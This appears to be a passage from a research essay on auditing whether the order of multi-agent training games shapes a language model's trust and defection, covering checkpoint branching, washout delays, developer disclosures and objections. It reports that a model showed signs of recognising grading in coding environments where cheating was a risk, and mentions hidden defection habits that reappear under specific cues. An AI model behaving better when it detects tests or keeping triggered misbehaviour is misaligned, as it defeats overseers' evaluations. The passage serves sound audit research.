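A second option is to branch from a shared checkpoint. The auditor takes one saved copy of the large model and varies only the order of the social games in the training that follows, so the expensive earlier training happens once. Comparing branches from the same checkpoint also removes some of the noise, because they share that earlier training. Suppose the auditor takes checkpoints from several separate runs and trains a pair of branches from each, one in each order. If results within a pair have a correlation of 0.5, 16 pairs compare the two orders as precisely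 as 32 independent runs per order, with half as many branches to train.

If all the branches come from a single checkpoint, however, the result applies only to that checkpoint. A model that had become distrustful before the branching point might react differently to the same games. Branching also can't detect an order effect that arose earlier, for instance between pretraining and the first round of fine-tuning. And a short branch may end before the effect appears.

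The substitute that takes the least compute is to put the games in the prompt without training the agent. This would reveal problems with saved notes, but it could miss effects that arise only in training.

### Finding the carrier and measuring how long it lasts

If two training orders lead to different behaviour, the auditor can look for what carries the effect by changing one thing at a time. If the effect disappears when the auditor renames the actions, the model was probably repeating labels. If it disappears when the auditor clears the model's notes, it was stored in the notes rather than the weights. If it remains after the notes are cleared but disappears with a new partner whose record the model can see, it was probably an expectation about the old partner.

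Replacing strategic lessons with neutral ones tests whether the lessons' content matters. But Madmoun and Lahlou's models earned more with neutral lessons than with no earlier games, so the audit also needs a condition without lessons.

The last step is to add a delay. Medical researchers often leave time between treatments, called a washout period, so that the first can wear off. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* recommends basing its length on scientific knowledge such as a drug's half-life. Nobody knows how quickly distrust fades in a language model, so the auditor would have to estimate this by giving every model the same unrelated training, such as programming tasks, and repeating the probes at several points along the way. If a gap of 28 points falls to 14 after 200 steps and to 7 after 400, the half-life is about 200 steps, and less than one point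 should remain by 1,000 steps.

A delay also helps separate two explanations of an order effect. Right after training, the two models differ in which game they played most recently. If the gap between them closes during the unrelated training, it was probably due to recency. If the gap stays the same, that suggests the early environment changed how the model learned from the later one.

Some of the repeated probes should use the payoff tables and action names of the early environments, in case the agent has kept a habit of defecting that appears only when those details are present, like the hidden misbehaviour that Dubiński and colleagues found.

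### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't carry out even the first step for most commercial models, because they don't know what the models trained on. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. The model went through "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" after pretraining, but the description of training doesn't name any environments or give their order. The card for an earlier Anthropic model, *Claude Fable 5*, describes its data in almost the same words.

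The tests in the Opus 5 card's multi-agent performance section cover web search and programming. Agents that work well as a team may all have the same goal, so these tests provide little evidence about how a model treats a partner with different interests. None of the card's headings refers to a social dilemma or a trust game.

Anthropic already evaluates several snapshots of a model during training when it assesses catastrophic risks, and takes the trend into account. Adding a few probe games to those evaluations would be a fairly small change. The company could also publish facts about its curriculum, such as what share of training involved other agents, whether those agents shared a reward, and at what stage the model met them. It could do this without revealing the tasks.

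### Objections

A full comparison is too expensive for a leading model, but some parts of an audit cost much less. Probing checkpoints requires no extra training, and keeping a log costs almost nothing. A developer could do both for every model, and train comparison branches only when the probes show a sudden change or when the model will negotiate on behalf of many people. Eight branches, four in each order, could still reveal a very large effect. But the test would be reliable only if the effect were more than twice the spread between runs, so finding nothing would not be very reassuring.

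Models may also recognise the probes as tests and behave better than usual. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports signs that the model thought it was being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where cheating the grader was a high risk, compared with about 3% in real use. It hardly ever wrote this down, so researchers had to look for the signs in the model's activations.

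If models from every branch recognise the probes as tests equally often, the comparison between orders can still be fair, although it may not predict how the models behave in real use. The problem is worse if the curriculum affects recognition. A model that has just trained on payoff tables may be quicker to spot one, and the auditor could mistake this for a change in trust. Auditors can reduce the problem by using probes that look like ordinary work, such as dividing tasks with another agent, and checking whether signs of recognition differ between branches.

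The most practical objection is that developers could mix all their environments together and not worry about order. This is a good default because mixed training did best overall in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, and without separate blocks of games, there is no block order to reverse.

But mixing environments within a stage doesn't remove the order of the stages. A model still goes through pretraining before fine-tuning, and companies add new environments to models that have already trained on old ones. Mixing may also encourage a model to treat different games as the same, and it left more hidden misbehaviour in Dubiński and colleagues' models than training on the good examples last did. Early defection could still become locked in when a model trains against copies of itself. An auditor would notice this only by training several models on the same mixture and checking whether they end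 up alike.
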